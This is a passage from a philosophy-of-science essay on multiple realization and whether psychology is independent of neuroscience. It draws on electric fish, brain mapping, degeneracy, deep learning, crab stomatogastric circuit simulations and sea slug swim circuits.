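He called this argument the "multiple realization thesis", which is confusing because other philosophers use that name for the claim that multiple realization occurs. Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, list Keeley among the philosophers who have challenged the existence of multiple realization, but later quote him calling it "seemingly unassailable in workaday science". Keeley thought we could find multiple realization without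 imagining Martians or intelligent computers, since different people realize the same psychological states differently "in an almost trivial sense".

### The dilemma

Keeley argues that the inference to autonomy is either circular or self-undermining. The problem is that knowing two animals realize one function differently requires knowing both that they perform the same function and that the structures performing it differ in ways that matter.

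Learning that the structures differ plainly takes anatomy and physiology. Nobody could discover just by watching the fish that *Gymnarchus* compares timing in its hindbrain and *Eigenmannia* in its midbrain. Deciding that the function is the same looks more like a job for psychology alone, but there are two ways of doing it, and both cause trouble for the argument:

1. Researchers might define the function from behaviour and let no discovery about the structures change the definition. In that case they have already treated the science of functions as independent, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.
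2. They might let anatomy and physiology help decide what the function is. In that case the two sciences depended on each other from the start, and the conclusion that they are independent contradicts the premises.

Keeley's earlier work on the electric sense supports the second description. A century ago nobody imagined such a sense, but biologists now attribute one to sharks, rays and many bony fish. Keeley (1999), in *Fixing content and function in neurobiological systems*, finds that they needed behavioural studies, neuroscience and evolutionary biology together to agree on what the sense was for. He was replying to Daniel Dennett, who had argued that there is no fact of the matter about such functions. Keeley thought Dennett reached that conclusion because his method drew evidence from only one of these fields.

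A defender of autonomy can still escape the dilemma by replying that the two sciences may have to cooperate only once. After physiologists established that two species have different circuits, psychologists could continue their work without consulting physiology again. The premise of the argument would depend on both sciences, but the everyday practice of psychology would not. The dilemma does not rule this out, so Keeley also needs evidence about how research on a multiply realized function proceeds.

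### What the fish contribute

Keeley takes his evidence from the jamming avoidance response in three genera of weakly electric fish. He treats the response as a real case of multiple realization and argues that the researchers who explained it moved constantly between levels of description.

The pacemaker experiments illustrate this. Whether a fish compares its neighbour's signal with its own pacemaker is a question about the algorithm, but only someone who knew about the pacemaker nucleus would think to ask it. Experimenters answered it by silencing the electric organ and watching the fish, and physiologists then knew to look for neurons that receive timing signals from two parts of the body. Studying neurons also provided evidence about the algorithm. For example, recordings from single neurons counted against the theory that *Eigenmannia* uses timing alone.

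We could object that Keeley chose a field that guaranteed this result. Neuroethologists study the neural basis of natural behaviour, so they have to combine neuroscience with behavioural science. Their success doesn't show that a purely behavioural science of jamming avoidance would have failed. In fact, Kawasaki's 1993 paper, which reported that the two fish use identical algorithms, was a behavioural study.

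This objection does not undermine Keeley's stated conclusion, because he does not claim that psychologists always need neurobiology. He concludes only that the mere fact of multiple realization cannot be the basis for an autonomous psychology. A single case in which multiple realization occurs and the sciences still help each other is enough to support that. Keeley ends by saying that he can accept a philosophy of science in which the sciences of function and of structure are equally important and neither comes first.

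### Brain maps as evidence against multiple realization

Bechtel and Mundale agree with Keeley that neuroscience matters to psychology, but they draw the opposite conclusion about multiple realization. The disagreement turns on one conditional:

*If different structures carry out the same psychological function, then neuroscience has little or no relevance to psychology.*

A defender of autonomy accepts the conditional and argues that because different structures do carry out the same function, neuroscience has little relevance. Bechtel and Mundale also accept the conditional, but they argue that because neuroscience has obviously been relevant, multiple realization is unlikely, at least among living organisms. Keeley thinks that multiple realization occurs and that neuroscience is relevant, which would make the conditional false.

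Bechtel and Mundale take their evidence from the way neuroscientists map brains. To tell one visual area from the next, researchers look at the types of cell, their connections, how the area lays out the visual field, and what its neurons respond to. They therefore identify an area partly by what it does. They also compare species. For example, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed in 1982 that the macaque brain processes visual information along two pathways, one for identifying objects and one for locating them, and this led researchers to similar pathways in humans. Bechtel and Mundale argue that neuroscientists could not work this way if each species performed its psychological functions with different structures.

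Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, replies that comparing species does not commit researchers to finding the same thing in each. Her best example is two neighbouring visual areas, V3 and V3A. In macaques, V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and V3A is not, while in humans it is the other way round. Researchers matched the areas across the two species by how each one lays out the visual field. A reviewer of one of the papers suggested swapping the human names so that the motion-sensitive area would be called V3 in both species. The researchers declined, but if they had agreed, the species would have seemed to differ in layout instead of function. So a function can look as if it always has the same realizer only because of how researchers named the areas.

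V3 and V3A are still only modest evidence for multiple realization. They show that motion sensitivity can shift to a neighboring area, but the neurons there may detect motion in the same way. The same doubt applies to the timing circuits of the two fish.

Bechtel and Mundale also appeal to brain imaging. Researchers usually fit each person's scan to a standard brain and average the results, and the averages show areas that many people use for the same task. Figdor points out that averaging removes individual differences, which are what a defender of multiple realization would want to see. In one set of scans from 12 people doing a task about the meanings of words and pictures, individuals showed active areas missing from the average.

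Another common imaging method is to scan people during two tasks that differ by one step and attribute any extra activity to that step. This only works if adding the step leaves the rest of the processing unchanged. Figdor describes a direct test of that assumption by Jennings and colleagues in 1997. People read words and judged either whether each word named something living or whether it contained the letter "a". They answered aloud, silently to themselves, or by clicking a mouse. The areas associated with judging meaning differed considerably depending on how people answered, although they should have been the same if the assumption held. One region, the left inferior frontal cortex, was active with all three ways of answering. Bechtel and Mundale could take that region to be the actual realizer, but Figdor thinks it could equally be a part that several different networks share.

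Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, also disputes the step from brain mapping to a denial of multiple realization.

### How common genuine cases are

Polger and Shapiro object that hardly anyone had said what a genuine case of multiple realization would have to be like, and this objection doesn't rely on the conditional. On OUPblog they conclude that multiple realization of the mind does not occur, or at least is far less obvious than most philosophers have assumed. In their summary for the Blog of the APA, they say that the usual evidence, including convergent evolution, often falls well short of establishing a definitive case. They allow that good evidence for some cases may already exist, and they defend an identity theory for some psychological capacities but not necessarily for all.

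The known differences between the two fish in Keeley's example may not meet Polger and Shapiro's conditions. If they don't, the fish are not a counterexample to the conditional, and Keeley would need another one. A defender of autonomy would also need another case to show that multiple realization occurs in nature.

Aizawa and Gillett think evidence for multiple realization is plentiful. They argue that even within one species, many psychological properties have different neural realizers in different individuals, and in the same individual at different times. Much of their evidence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, where many neurons respond to lines at particular angles. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the arrangement of these preferred angles varies between animals of the same species. Horton and Hocking (1996) found that the columns of cells that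 favour one eye vary in size between normal macaques. Even in adult animals, a small percentage of dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions through which neurons receive many of their signals, appear or disappear over a few months.

These differences are real, but it isn't clear that they affect how the animals see. Aizawa and Gillett acknowledge that it would be desirable to link the differences to the causal powers of neurons, and then to a particular cognitive capacity, but that neuroscience can't yet do this. Polger and Shapiro would probably attribute them to ordinary variation, which doesn't count as multiple realization under their conditions. So the two sides can agree on every measurement in V1 and still disagree about whether V1 is a case of multiple realization.

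Figdor's case is stronger because it involves interventions. She borrows the biological concept of degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to produce the same result. Fasciclin and the Abelson tyrosine kinase are fruit fly proteins with no obvious similarity in structure. Deleting the gene for either one causes no gross abnormality in the nervous system, but deleting both genes causes major defects. This suggests that each protein can make up for the loss of the other.

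Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2002) reported something comparable in human brains. They compared scans of healthy people doing tasks that involve meaning, such as naming pictures, with scans of patients with brain damage who could do the same tasks at normal levels. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy people, and their own scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the cortical areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

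The usual objection to evidence from brain injury has less force here, since the patients performed normally. But their brains may have reorganized after the damage, so the result doesn't show that a healthy brain has a backup system. It also doesn't show whether the other areas do the job differently or in much the same way.

Figdor describes a way to measure degeneracy within one individual by counting how many areas a researcher has to damage before performance suffers. Suppose areas A and B together can do a task, and so can C and D. Disabling both pairs takes two lesions. Now suppose the working pairs are A with B, and B with C. There are still two ways of doing the task, but a single lesion to B disables both. A researcher who found that B was indispensable might wrongly conclude that there was only one way.

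The count can also mislead in the other direction. If any two of A, B and C are enough, a single lesion always leaves a working pair, so it takes two lesions to cause a deficit. That is the same count as for the completely separate pairs, even though every pair here shares an area with every other. Lesion counts alone therefore don't show how many realizers there are or how much they overlap.

Figdor doesn't treat every case of degeneracy as multiple realization. Two kidneys, for example, do the same job but are duplicates. Reading is harder to classify. People can read a word by recognizing it and retrieving its meaning, or by converting its letters to sounds. These routes may be two realizers of reading if it is one function, but if reading by meaning and reading by sound are separate functions, each may have only one realizer.

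Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that different creatures have different physical realizations of the same psychological properties. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, replies that a function limits what can perform it, and that the more a function involves, the fewer things can perform it. A brain has to do far more than a corkscrew, including much that does not consist of neurons firing.

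Cao applies this to a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same input-output function. Neurons produce electrical pulses, which sound easy to copy, but they also change their own state in ways that alter their future responses, and Cao suggests counting those changes as part of the output. Neurons also respond to diffusing chemicals, including some involved in the cell's energy supply, and interact with nearby cells called astrocytes, which help regulate their connections. A chip that reproduced all of this might have to be so much like a neuron that it would hardly count as an alternative to one.

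Even a property with no function can be impossible to change without changing how the system works. The brain's greyish-pink colour does nothing for it, but Cao thinks there is plausibly no set of green materials with exactly the brain's functional properties. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green brain that works just like ours.

This argument is about whole minds. Cao is agnostic "or even optimistic" about multiple realization of very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter to them. Cao describes some artificial networks as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow capacities. Jamming avoidance, defined as shifting frequency away from a signal that differs by a few hertz, is about as narrow as a natural behaviour gets, so Keeley and Cao could both be right.

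### Why realization connects the sciences

Aizawa and Gillett agree with Keeley and think there is a general reason why he is right. They give the name No Constraint Principle to a slightly generalized form of the conditional behind the dispute: if one science studies properties that are multiply realized by properties another science studies, then neither science constrains the other. They argue that the principle is false because of the nature of realization.

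One of their examples is a potassium channel, a gate in the wall of a neuron that lets potassium ions through quickly while blocking other ions. The channel consists of several protein parts that shift position when the electric charge nearby changes, forming an opening with the right chemical properties. Together the parts give the channel its ability to let potassium through, which no single part has.

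Each description of the channel constrains the other. If we know that the channel passes potassium and blocks other ions, we can reject any account of its parts that would let every ion through. Knowing the shapes and chemistry of the parts also lets us reject any account of the channel that requires them to do something they can't. The same would be true of a second channel made of different proteins. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that the sciences should constrain each other wherever realization occurs, as long as at least one of them has a well-confirmed theory.

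Aizawa and Gillett also use this picture against an argument by Jaegwon Kim. Kim reasoned that two realizers count as different only if they have significantly different causal powers, so the property they realize must be just as mixed, which makes it unfit for scientific laws. They reply that different contributions can add up to the same result, as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both make 8. Kim's conclusion follows only if a realizer has to share its powers with the property it realizes, and the proteins in the channel don't.

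Their argument against the No Constraint Principle is convincing, but it supports multiple realization less than they suggest. They say their view predicts that the sciences will constrain each other, but an identity theorist would predict this too, since if pain were a brain process, every discovery about that process would be a discovery about pain. Realization produces the constraint, whether there is one realizer or many. So we can't tell whether multiple realization is common from the fact that neuroscience and psychology help each other.

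Aizawa and Gillett also doubt that Fodor ever held the principle. In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), Fodor wrote that a psychological theory must be wrong if it attributes to an organism a state that none of its physiological mechanisms could realize. He described the relation between psychology and neurology as one of "fit and mutual adjustment". They read his later scepticism as being about the neuroscience of his day, which he thought too undeveloped to help much. If they are right, Keeley has a good objection to an argument that many people have drawn from Fodor, but not necessarily to Fodor's own view.

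### Chess and deep learning

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, make a similar point with chess. People can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a computer, so a pawn doesn't have to be a particular size or material. McGrath and Russin argue that someone studying strategy can ignore what the pieces are made of because they already know the rules. An observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from the pieces themselves. For example, the eight pieces in the front row have the same shape and size, which strongly suggests that they all move the same way. Cognitive scientists are in the observer's position, since they don't already know the rules of the mind.

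The chess example shows that structure can be a clue to function even when the function has many possible realizers, but not how often it will be a good clue. Makers of chess sets shape the pawns alike so that players can recognize them, but nobody shaped neurons or the units of a trained network to be recognizable. McGrath and Russin acknowledge that some realizations may be uninformative, as a chess set of coconuts would be.

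McGrath and Russin apply the argument to a dispute about neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were at best "mere" implementations of the symbol-processing systems that psychologists already described. If so, psychologists could ignore them. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can still teach us something, because psychologists rarely specify a capacity completely. A linguist may say that people combine words according to grammatical structure without saying exactly which operations they use. If a language model does the same thing, researchers can look inside it to see which operations it uses and whether it learned them from its training text or needed them built in.

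McGrath and Russin cite Manning and colleagues (2020), who recovered grammatical trees from the internal states of language models. Recovering the trees doesn't prove that a model uses them to produce its sentences, but McGrath and Russin also cite later evidence that this structure plays a causal role in a model's grammatical behaviour.

Artificial networks also pose a difficulty for Bechtel and Mundale. Suppose a network could plan and control its actions as a person does. To preserve a single realizer, an identity theorist might say that the network has a prefrontal cortex too, meaning whatever part of it does the planning. But "prefrontal cortex" would then name a function, and that function would itself be multiply realized, in brains and in networks. Bechtel and Mundale could reply that their conclusion was limited to organisms, but a general identity theory would still have to account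 for the network.

McGrath and Russin call deep networks the most plausible candidates so far for realizing a human capacity, but they don't claim to have shown that any existing network does. They say that a conclusive case will need more detailed work.

### What the disagreement is about

Much of this dispute comes from using "autonomy" for two different claims. The first, which is the sense used here, is that psychology can proceed independently of neuroscience. McGrath and Russin call this methodological autonomy. The second, which they call ontological autonomy, is that psychological kinds are irreducible, so we could not explain the same things using the vocabulary of neuroscience instead. Philosophers have also supported autonomy by claiming that higher-level explanations have a generality that lower-level ones lack, an idea Ross (2020) discusses in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal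 Perspective*.

A science can be irreducible to another without being independent of it. Economists may never be able to do without the concept of money, but they can still learn from finding out that a country's coins are easy to forge. Fodor's argument about bridge laws was mainly for irreducibility. Keeley's dilemma doesn't address that argument, though Kim's proposal of a separate reduction for each kind of structure does.

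| | Does multiple realization occur? | Can findings about structure inform psychology? |
|---|---|---|
| The argument Keeley attacks | yes | no |
| Keeley | yes | yes |
| Bechtel and Mundale | unlikely among organisms | yes |
| Polger and Shapiro | less often than philosophers think | yes |
| Cao | unlikely for whole minds, perhaps for narrow capacities | yes |
| Aizawa and Gillett | yes, widely | yes |
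| Figdor | a live hypothesis with some good evidence | yes |
| McGrath and Russin | plausible, especially with artificial networks | yes |

Once we separate the two claims, everyone in the table except the defender of the original argument agrees that findings about structure can inform psychology. Figdor mentions one supporter of independence, the psychologist Max Coltheart, who sees no use in psychology for data about where or how the brain realizes a function. Multiple realization doesn't support that view, so he needs another reason for it.

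Clearer definitions won't remove all of the disagreement about how often multiple realization occurs, because some of it is experimental. Aizawa and Gillett treat differences between individual brains as multiple realization where Polger and Shapiro would probably see only ordinary variation. Settling this would take experiments that show whether the differences change how the brain performs the function. Cao's disagreement with Putnam is also partly experimental, because it depends on which of a neuron's many activities contribute to thought.

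On autonomy, Figdor suggests it is more practical to ask how much we can infer about a system's parts from an analysis of its task, or about the task from the parts. If each function had exactly one realizer, and each structure only one function, a list of the steps in reading would also serve as a guide to the parts of the brain that carry them out. Where degeneracy is common, steps and parts won't match one to one. Researchers can still use each to test the other, but they can't assume that a given step corresponds to a single part, or that a part does the same job in every brain.

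## Crab and sea slug circuits that reach the same rhythm in different ways

In crabs, lobsters and sea slugs, some neurons are so distinctive that researchers can find the same one in every animal of a species, and sometimes in related species, and check whether it does the same job in each animal. Crabs of one species share a wiring plan for the circuit that moves part of the stomach, but the electrical properties of the neurons differ between individuals. Two species of sea slug both swim by bending from side to side, although their corresponding neurons are connected differently.

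### How the stomach circuit keeps its rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, which repeatedly widens and narrows the pyloric region of the stomach. Three types of neuron fire bursts (rapid series of impulses) in turn: the pyloric dilator (PD), lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons. In lobsters, the cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

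The two PD neurons have electrical connections to a single anterior burster (AB) neuron, and the three burst together as a pacemaker. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences LP and PY, which fire on the rebound once the inhibition wears off. LP rebounds first because its inhibition comes mostly from AB and wears off quickly, while PY's comes mostly from the PD neurons and wears off more slowly. LP and PY also inhibit each other, and LP inhibits the pacemaker.

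### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used computer simulations to find out how precisely an animal has to set up this circuit. They simplified it to three model cells, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, with seven synapses between them. The current through each synapse was

I = g · s · (V − E)

Here g is the synapse's strength in nanosiemens (nS), and s rises from 0 towards 1 as the sending neuron becomes active. V is the receiving neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it. If V is −50 millivolts and E is −80, a fully active synapse of 3 nS passes 0.09 nanoamps, while one of 100 nS passes 3 nanoamps, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron close to E.

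After the pacemaker stops firing, s decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds at the fast synapses and 100 milliseconds at the slow ones. After 100 milliseconds, about 8% of the fast inhibition and 37% of the slow inhibition remain.

Prinz and colleagues let each of the four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS. Each of the three synapses onto PY could have any of those strengths or 1 nS. They combined these options with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how much current each type of ion channel could pass. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting networks (5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6).

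| Standard | Networks that met it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Fifteen features of the rhythm within the range found in lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The first standard required LP to start and stop before PY, and the pacemaker to finish before LP began. The second required each of fifteen features to fall within two standard deviations of the average in recordings of 99 lobsters, so a cycle could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Six of these features are the length of the cycle, the lengths of the three bursts and the two gaps between successive bursts. The other nine are sums and ratios of those six, so the standard is less strict than fifteen independent limits would be, although the limits on the ratios do exclude some further networks.

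The networks that met the stricter standard had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from zero to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of these networks. This synapse is also weak in real animals, which suggests that the model reproduces some of the limits on the real circuit.

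The settings still matter, since almost 98% of the networks failed the stricter standard. Some failed because a neuron stayed silent or fired continuously, and others because PY fired before LP. Networks with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their cells differed, so the right strength for one synapse depends on the rest of the network.

The range of acceptable rhythms was wide, which might explain why so many settings worked. To test this, Prinz and colleagues chose one fast, one medium and one slow network and, for each, collected all the others that came within 10% of it on all fifteen features. They found 534, 633 and 207 networks respectively. Within each group, most synapses still varied over their full range, although the choice of pacemaker was narrower. Describing the rhythm much more finely therefore left most of the structural variation in place, which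 is hard to reconcile with Bechtel and Mundale's argument that multiple realization mostly disappears when function and structure are described at the same grain.

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result with a simpler kind of model. Its circuits all produce pyloric bursts that start and stop in the same order and with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the range allowed. However, in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), which uses a modified version of the 2004 model, changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own ion channels.

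### Differences between living animals

A simulation can show which settings would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to challenge Prinz and colleagues on this question.

Measurements from crabs do vary considerably. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports measurements of three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 preparations. A conductance is a measure of how easily current passes through a given type of channel. The largest value was 3.1 times the smallest for one conductance, 4.0 times for another and 2.9 times for the third. The neuron belongs to the stomatogastric ganglion, but Prinz and colleagues left it out of their model.

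This supports the claim that healthy neurons of the same type can differ severalfold, but it doesn't show that living animals use the whole range in the simulations, where some synapses varied from 0 to 100 nS. Prinz and colleagues also pointed out that neuromodulators, chemicals in the nervous system, make the real circuit produce many different patterns. A network that had to work under all those conditions might have fewer acceptable settings than one that only produced the normal rhythm.

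### Why an average can fail

Golowasch and colleagues showed that averaging varied measurements to describe a typical neuron can produce a neuron that behaves unlike any of those measured.

Researchers built 2,000 model neurons with random conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. They then built another neuron from the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes per burst. A neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start a second spike and enough potassium conductance to recover from the first, so it fires only one spike if either is too low. Each of the 164 had too little of at least one, but the averaged neuron had enough of both.

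Suppose, as a simplification, that a second spike requires a sodium conductance of at least 100 and a potassium conductance of at least 25. (The units are millisiemens per square centimetre.) Two of the neurons that Golowasch and colleagues describe fire one spike for opposite reasons:

| Model neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little potassium conductance | 400 | 20 | 1 |
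| Too little sodium conductance | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Midpoint of these two | 225 | 60 | more than 1, under the simplified rule |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

The midpoint has enough of both to fire again. One simulated neuron had almost exactly these values, 229 and 60.2, and it did fire more than one spike per burst, although its other conductances were different too.

On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies in the empty space between the arms. Golowasch and colleagues tried 500 more neurons within one standard deviation of that average, allowing for correlations between the conductances, and only 28% fired one spike. Averaging did work for neurons that fired more than one spike per burst.

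Figdor objected that averaged brain scans hide differences between people. Here the average also fails to match what any neuron in the sample does. Measuring sodium conductance in one group of animals and potassium conductance in another would not reveal the problem, because the L appears only when researchers measure both in the same neuron.

A connection found in a single animal may not be typical of its species. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023) reports that early researchers assumed one clear example of a connection between two identified neurons would hold for the whole species. Some wiring diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago may include connections that researchers had observed only once or twice.

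### Heat and injury

Crabs don't regulate their body temperature, so their circuits have to work in cold and warm water. Over a moderate range, warming speeds up the pyloric rhythm, but the neurons still fire at the same relative points in the cycle. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (2015) describes this result in both living crabs and nervous systems removed from the body.

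Animals begin to differ at higher temperatures. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, experimenters isolated the pacemakers of 14 animals from the rest of the circuit and warmed them from 11 to 31°C. Three sped up throughout. Seven crashed, meaning they stopped bursting regularly. The other four levelled off or slowed down at high temperatures.

*In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that warming living crabs from 11 to 28°C also made both rhythms irregular at high temperatures. The heart rhythm recovered when the water cooled, but the temperature at which it failed and the way it recovered differed from crab to crab.

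Crab pacemakers that behave alike at 11°C therefore don't always behave alike at 31°C. But the heating experiments alone don't show that differences in conductance cause them to diverge. A crab's history may also matter, since *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) links the circuit's tolerance of heat and cold to the animals' habitat and the temperatures they had adjusted to.

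Another sea slug, *Tritonia*, swims by bending its body up and down, and one of its swim neurons, C2, acts on another, VSI. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* (2014) reports that this synapse varied considerably between animals without visibly affecting normal swimming. When the experimenters cut a nerve connecting the two sides of the brain, some animals lost more of their ability to swim than others, and the loss was related to how the synapse worked. They then used electrodes to add artificial inhibition from C2 to VSI, which changed how badly the injury disrupted the rhythm but didn't affect the rhythm of the intact circuit.

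Disturbances like these show that a structural difference matters, as Shapiro's criterion requires. But they do so by making the animals behave differently, which casts doubt on whether the animals shared a function, as multiple realization also requires. Stating the range of conditions in advance resolves this problem. Two *Tritonia* can perform the same function if it is defined as swimming with an uninjured brain, and the injury then reveals a difference in how they do it. They are not equivalent if the function also includes swimming after the injury.

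### One mechanism with different settings

Shapiro's criterion would not count every difference between two crabs as multiple realization. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) note that when a current varies between animals, the variation may have little effect on the circuit's output, or something else may compensate for it. Variation that has little effect is like the difference between a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, but variation that something else compensates for does affect how the circuit works.

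But compensation doesn't necessarily make a new mechanism. The rate of a mechanical watch depends on a spring and a balance wheel. If a watchmaker doubles both the stiffness of the spring and the wheel's resistance to turning, the watch keeps the same time. Either change alone would alter the rate, yet most of us would say the watch works as it did before. Similarly, we could describe the working pyloric networks as one mechanism with different parameters. In each, a pacemaker bursts, the other two cells follow in the right order, and the strengths of the parts balance.

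The L-shaped region fits this view. The neuron at its corner has a sodium conductance of 50 and a potassium conductance of 20, and it also fires one spike per burst. The other conductances are the same in all three examples. So we could probably get from the neuron with too little potassium conductance to the one with too little sodium conductance by lowering sodium and then raising potassium, and the neuron would fire a single spike per burst the whole way. There is no obvious point along the way where the mechanism changes.

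Prinz and colleagues use both descriptions. Their title refers to "disparate circuit parameters", but their abstract says that similar activity can arise from "widely disparate sets of underlying mechanisms". Most of their evidence supports only the first description, since every simulated network starts from the same plan. But one of the available synaptic strengths was 0 nS, which removes the synapse. Some of the networks with realistic rhythms therefore lacked connections that others had, which is harder to describe as only a difference in parameters.

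Changing a setting can also change which neuron controls the timing. When two neurons inhibit each other and take turns firing, the active neuron may weaken and release its partner, or the silent neuron may recover enough to escape the inhibition and take over. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022) describes experiments on such circuits, built by linking pairs of crab neurons through artificial synapses. Circuits that use different mechanisms can look alike in normal conditions, but in these experiments they differed in how well they withstood disturbances.

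The circuits of most pairs of crabs are probably not a clear case of multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro exclude ordinary variation within a kind, and a threefold difference in one conductance seems to be that kind of variation. A pair is most likely to qualify if one circuit lacks a connection that the other has, or if a different cell controls the timing in each. Simulations and artificial circuits show that such pairs are possible, but not yet that two healthy crabs differ in this way.

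### Two sea slugs with different wiring

*Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* are sea slugs that swim by bending left and right. They probably inherited this behaviour from their most recent common ancestor, whereas the two electric fish evolved their shared behaviour independently. The neuroscientist Paul Katz told Medical Xpress (2017) that people naturally assume similar behaviours with a common origin have similar neural mechanisms.

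Katz and Akira Sakurai compared the circuits one neuron at a time. *Sea slug swimming surprise* describes how their team looked for *Melibe*'s swim neurons in *Dendronotus* by injecting fluorescent dye into cells in the corresponding part of the brain. They found matching pairs, each with one neuron on the left side of the brain and one on the right. The names of these neurons begin with Si, for swim interneuron.

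Neither species relies on a pacemaker neuron that bursts by itself, according to *Pairing cellular and synaptic dynamics into building blocks of rhythmic neural circuits* (2024). *Dendronotus* instead has a half-centre oscillator, in which two units with no rhythm of their own inhibit each other and take turns firing. T. Graham Brown proposed the idea in 1911 after experiments on walking in cats with severed spinal cords.

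In *Dendronotus*, the rhythm-generating circuit has only four neurons: a left and right Si2, and a left and right Si3. Each inhibits its counterpart on the other side. Sakurai (2016), in *A simple half-center network oscillator with a twist*, describes the arrangement as twisted because each Si3 excites the Si2 on the opposite side, so that the two work as a unit.

*Melibe*'s circuit has four pairs of neurons. Si1 and Si2 on the same side are electrically connected, and both inhibit the Si1 and Si2 on the other side. Si3 also inhibits other neurons in the circuit, and it adjusts a rhythm they can produce without it.

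| | *Melibe* | *Dendronotus* |
|---|---|---|
| Si1 | part of the rhythm-generating circuit | outside the circuit, starts and speeds up the rhythm |
| Si2 | part of the circuit | part of the circuit |
| Si3 | inhibits other neurons and adjusts the rhythm | excites Si2 and drives the rhythm |
| Si4 | part of the circuit | no counterpart identified |
| Blocking Si3's synapses | rhythm slows | rhythm stops |

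In *Dendronotus*, Si1 acts as a command neuron, which switches a behaviour on without generating its pattern. Sakurai (2019) reports in *Command neuron for a half-center oscillator* that he and Katz could imitate Si1's effects by steadily exciting Si3 and artificially strengthening the synapse from Si3 to Si2. A researcher who had studied only *Melibe*, where Si1 is part of the rhythm generator, would be wrong to expect the same of the corresponding neuron in *Dendronotus*.

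### Rewiring a sea slug's brain

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper* (Sakurai, 2017). Sakurai and Katz used curare, the drug that silences electric organs in fish, to block the synapses that Si3 makes onto other neurons. The rhythm slowed in *Melibe* and stopped in *Dendronotus*.

They then replaced the blocked synapses with artificial ones, using dynamic clamp. Electrodes measure the voltages of two neurons, and a computer calculates the current that a synapse between them would pass, much as Prinz and colleagues' equation does. The computer injects that current into the receiving neuron, updating it in real time as the voltages change. When Sakurai and Katz restored Si3's excitation of Si2 in this way, the *Dendronotus* rhythm returned immediately. This confirmed that the rhythm had stopped because those synapses were blocked,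 not because curare had some other effect on the brain.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave the *Dendronotus* neurons artificial connections modelled on those in *Melibe*. Medical Xpress reports that the brain then produced the kind of rhythmic, alternating activity that would underlie swimming. Sakurai specifies that the rewired neurons burst like *Melibe* neurons under curare, so the researchers had reproduced only the slower rhythm that *Melibe* produces without Si3's synapses. They measured activity in the brain, so the result does not show that a rewired slug could swim.

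Even so, the experiment provides evidence that can't come from comparing two species. *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* have evolved separately since their common ancestor, so their neurons could differ in many ways besides wiring. In the experiment, the same *Dendronotus* cells produced alternating bursts under two wiring plans, one with Si3's excitation and one without. Sakurai and Katz concluded that the two mechanisms had diverged but were still interchangeable.

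The sea slugs meet Shapiro's criterion more clearly than the crabs do. The difference in Si3's connections affects how the rhythm arises, since one species needs those connections and the other doesn't. The difference is also between species, so it isn't ordinary variation between individuals. And adjusting Si3 alone doesn't seem enough to turn one circuit into the other. Weakening its excitation in *Dendronotus* to zero stops the rhythm, so other connections have to change as well.

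Bechtel and Mundale could reply that whether the circuits differ depends on how finely we describe them. Both contain groups of neurons that inhibit each other across the brain and fire in alternation, so at that level they are two versions of one algorithm. But a description that leaves out what Si3 does can't explain why curare slows one animal's rhythm and stops the other's. The finer description is the right one for predicting what happens when a connection fails, and at that level the sea slugs are a good case of multiple realization.

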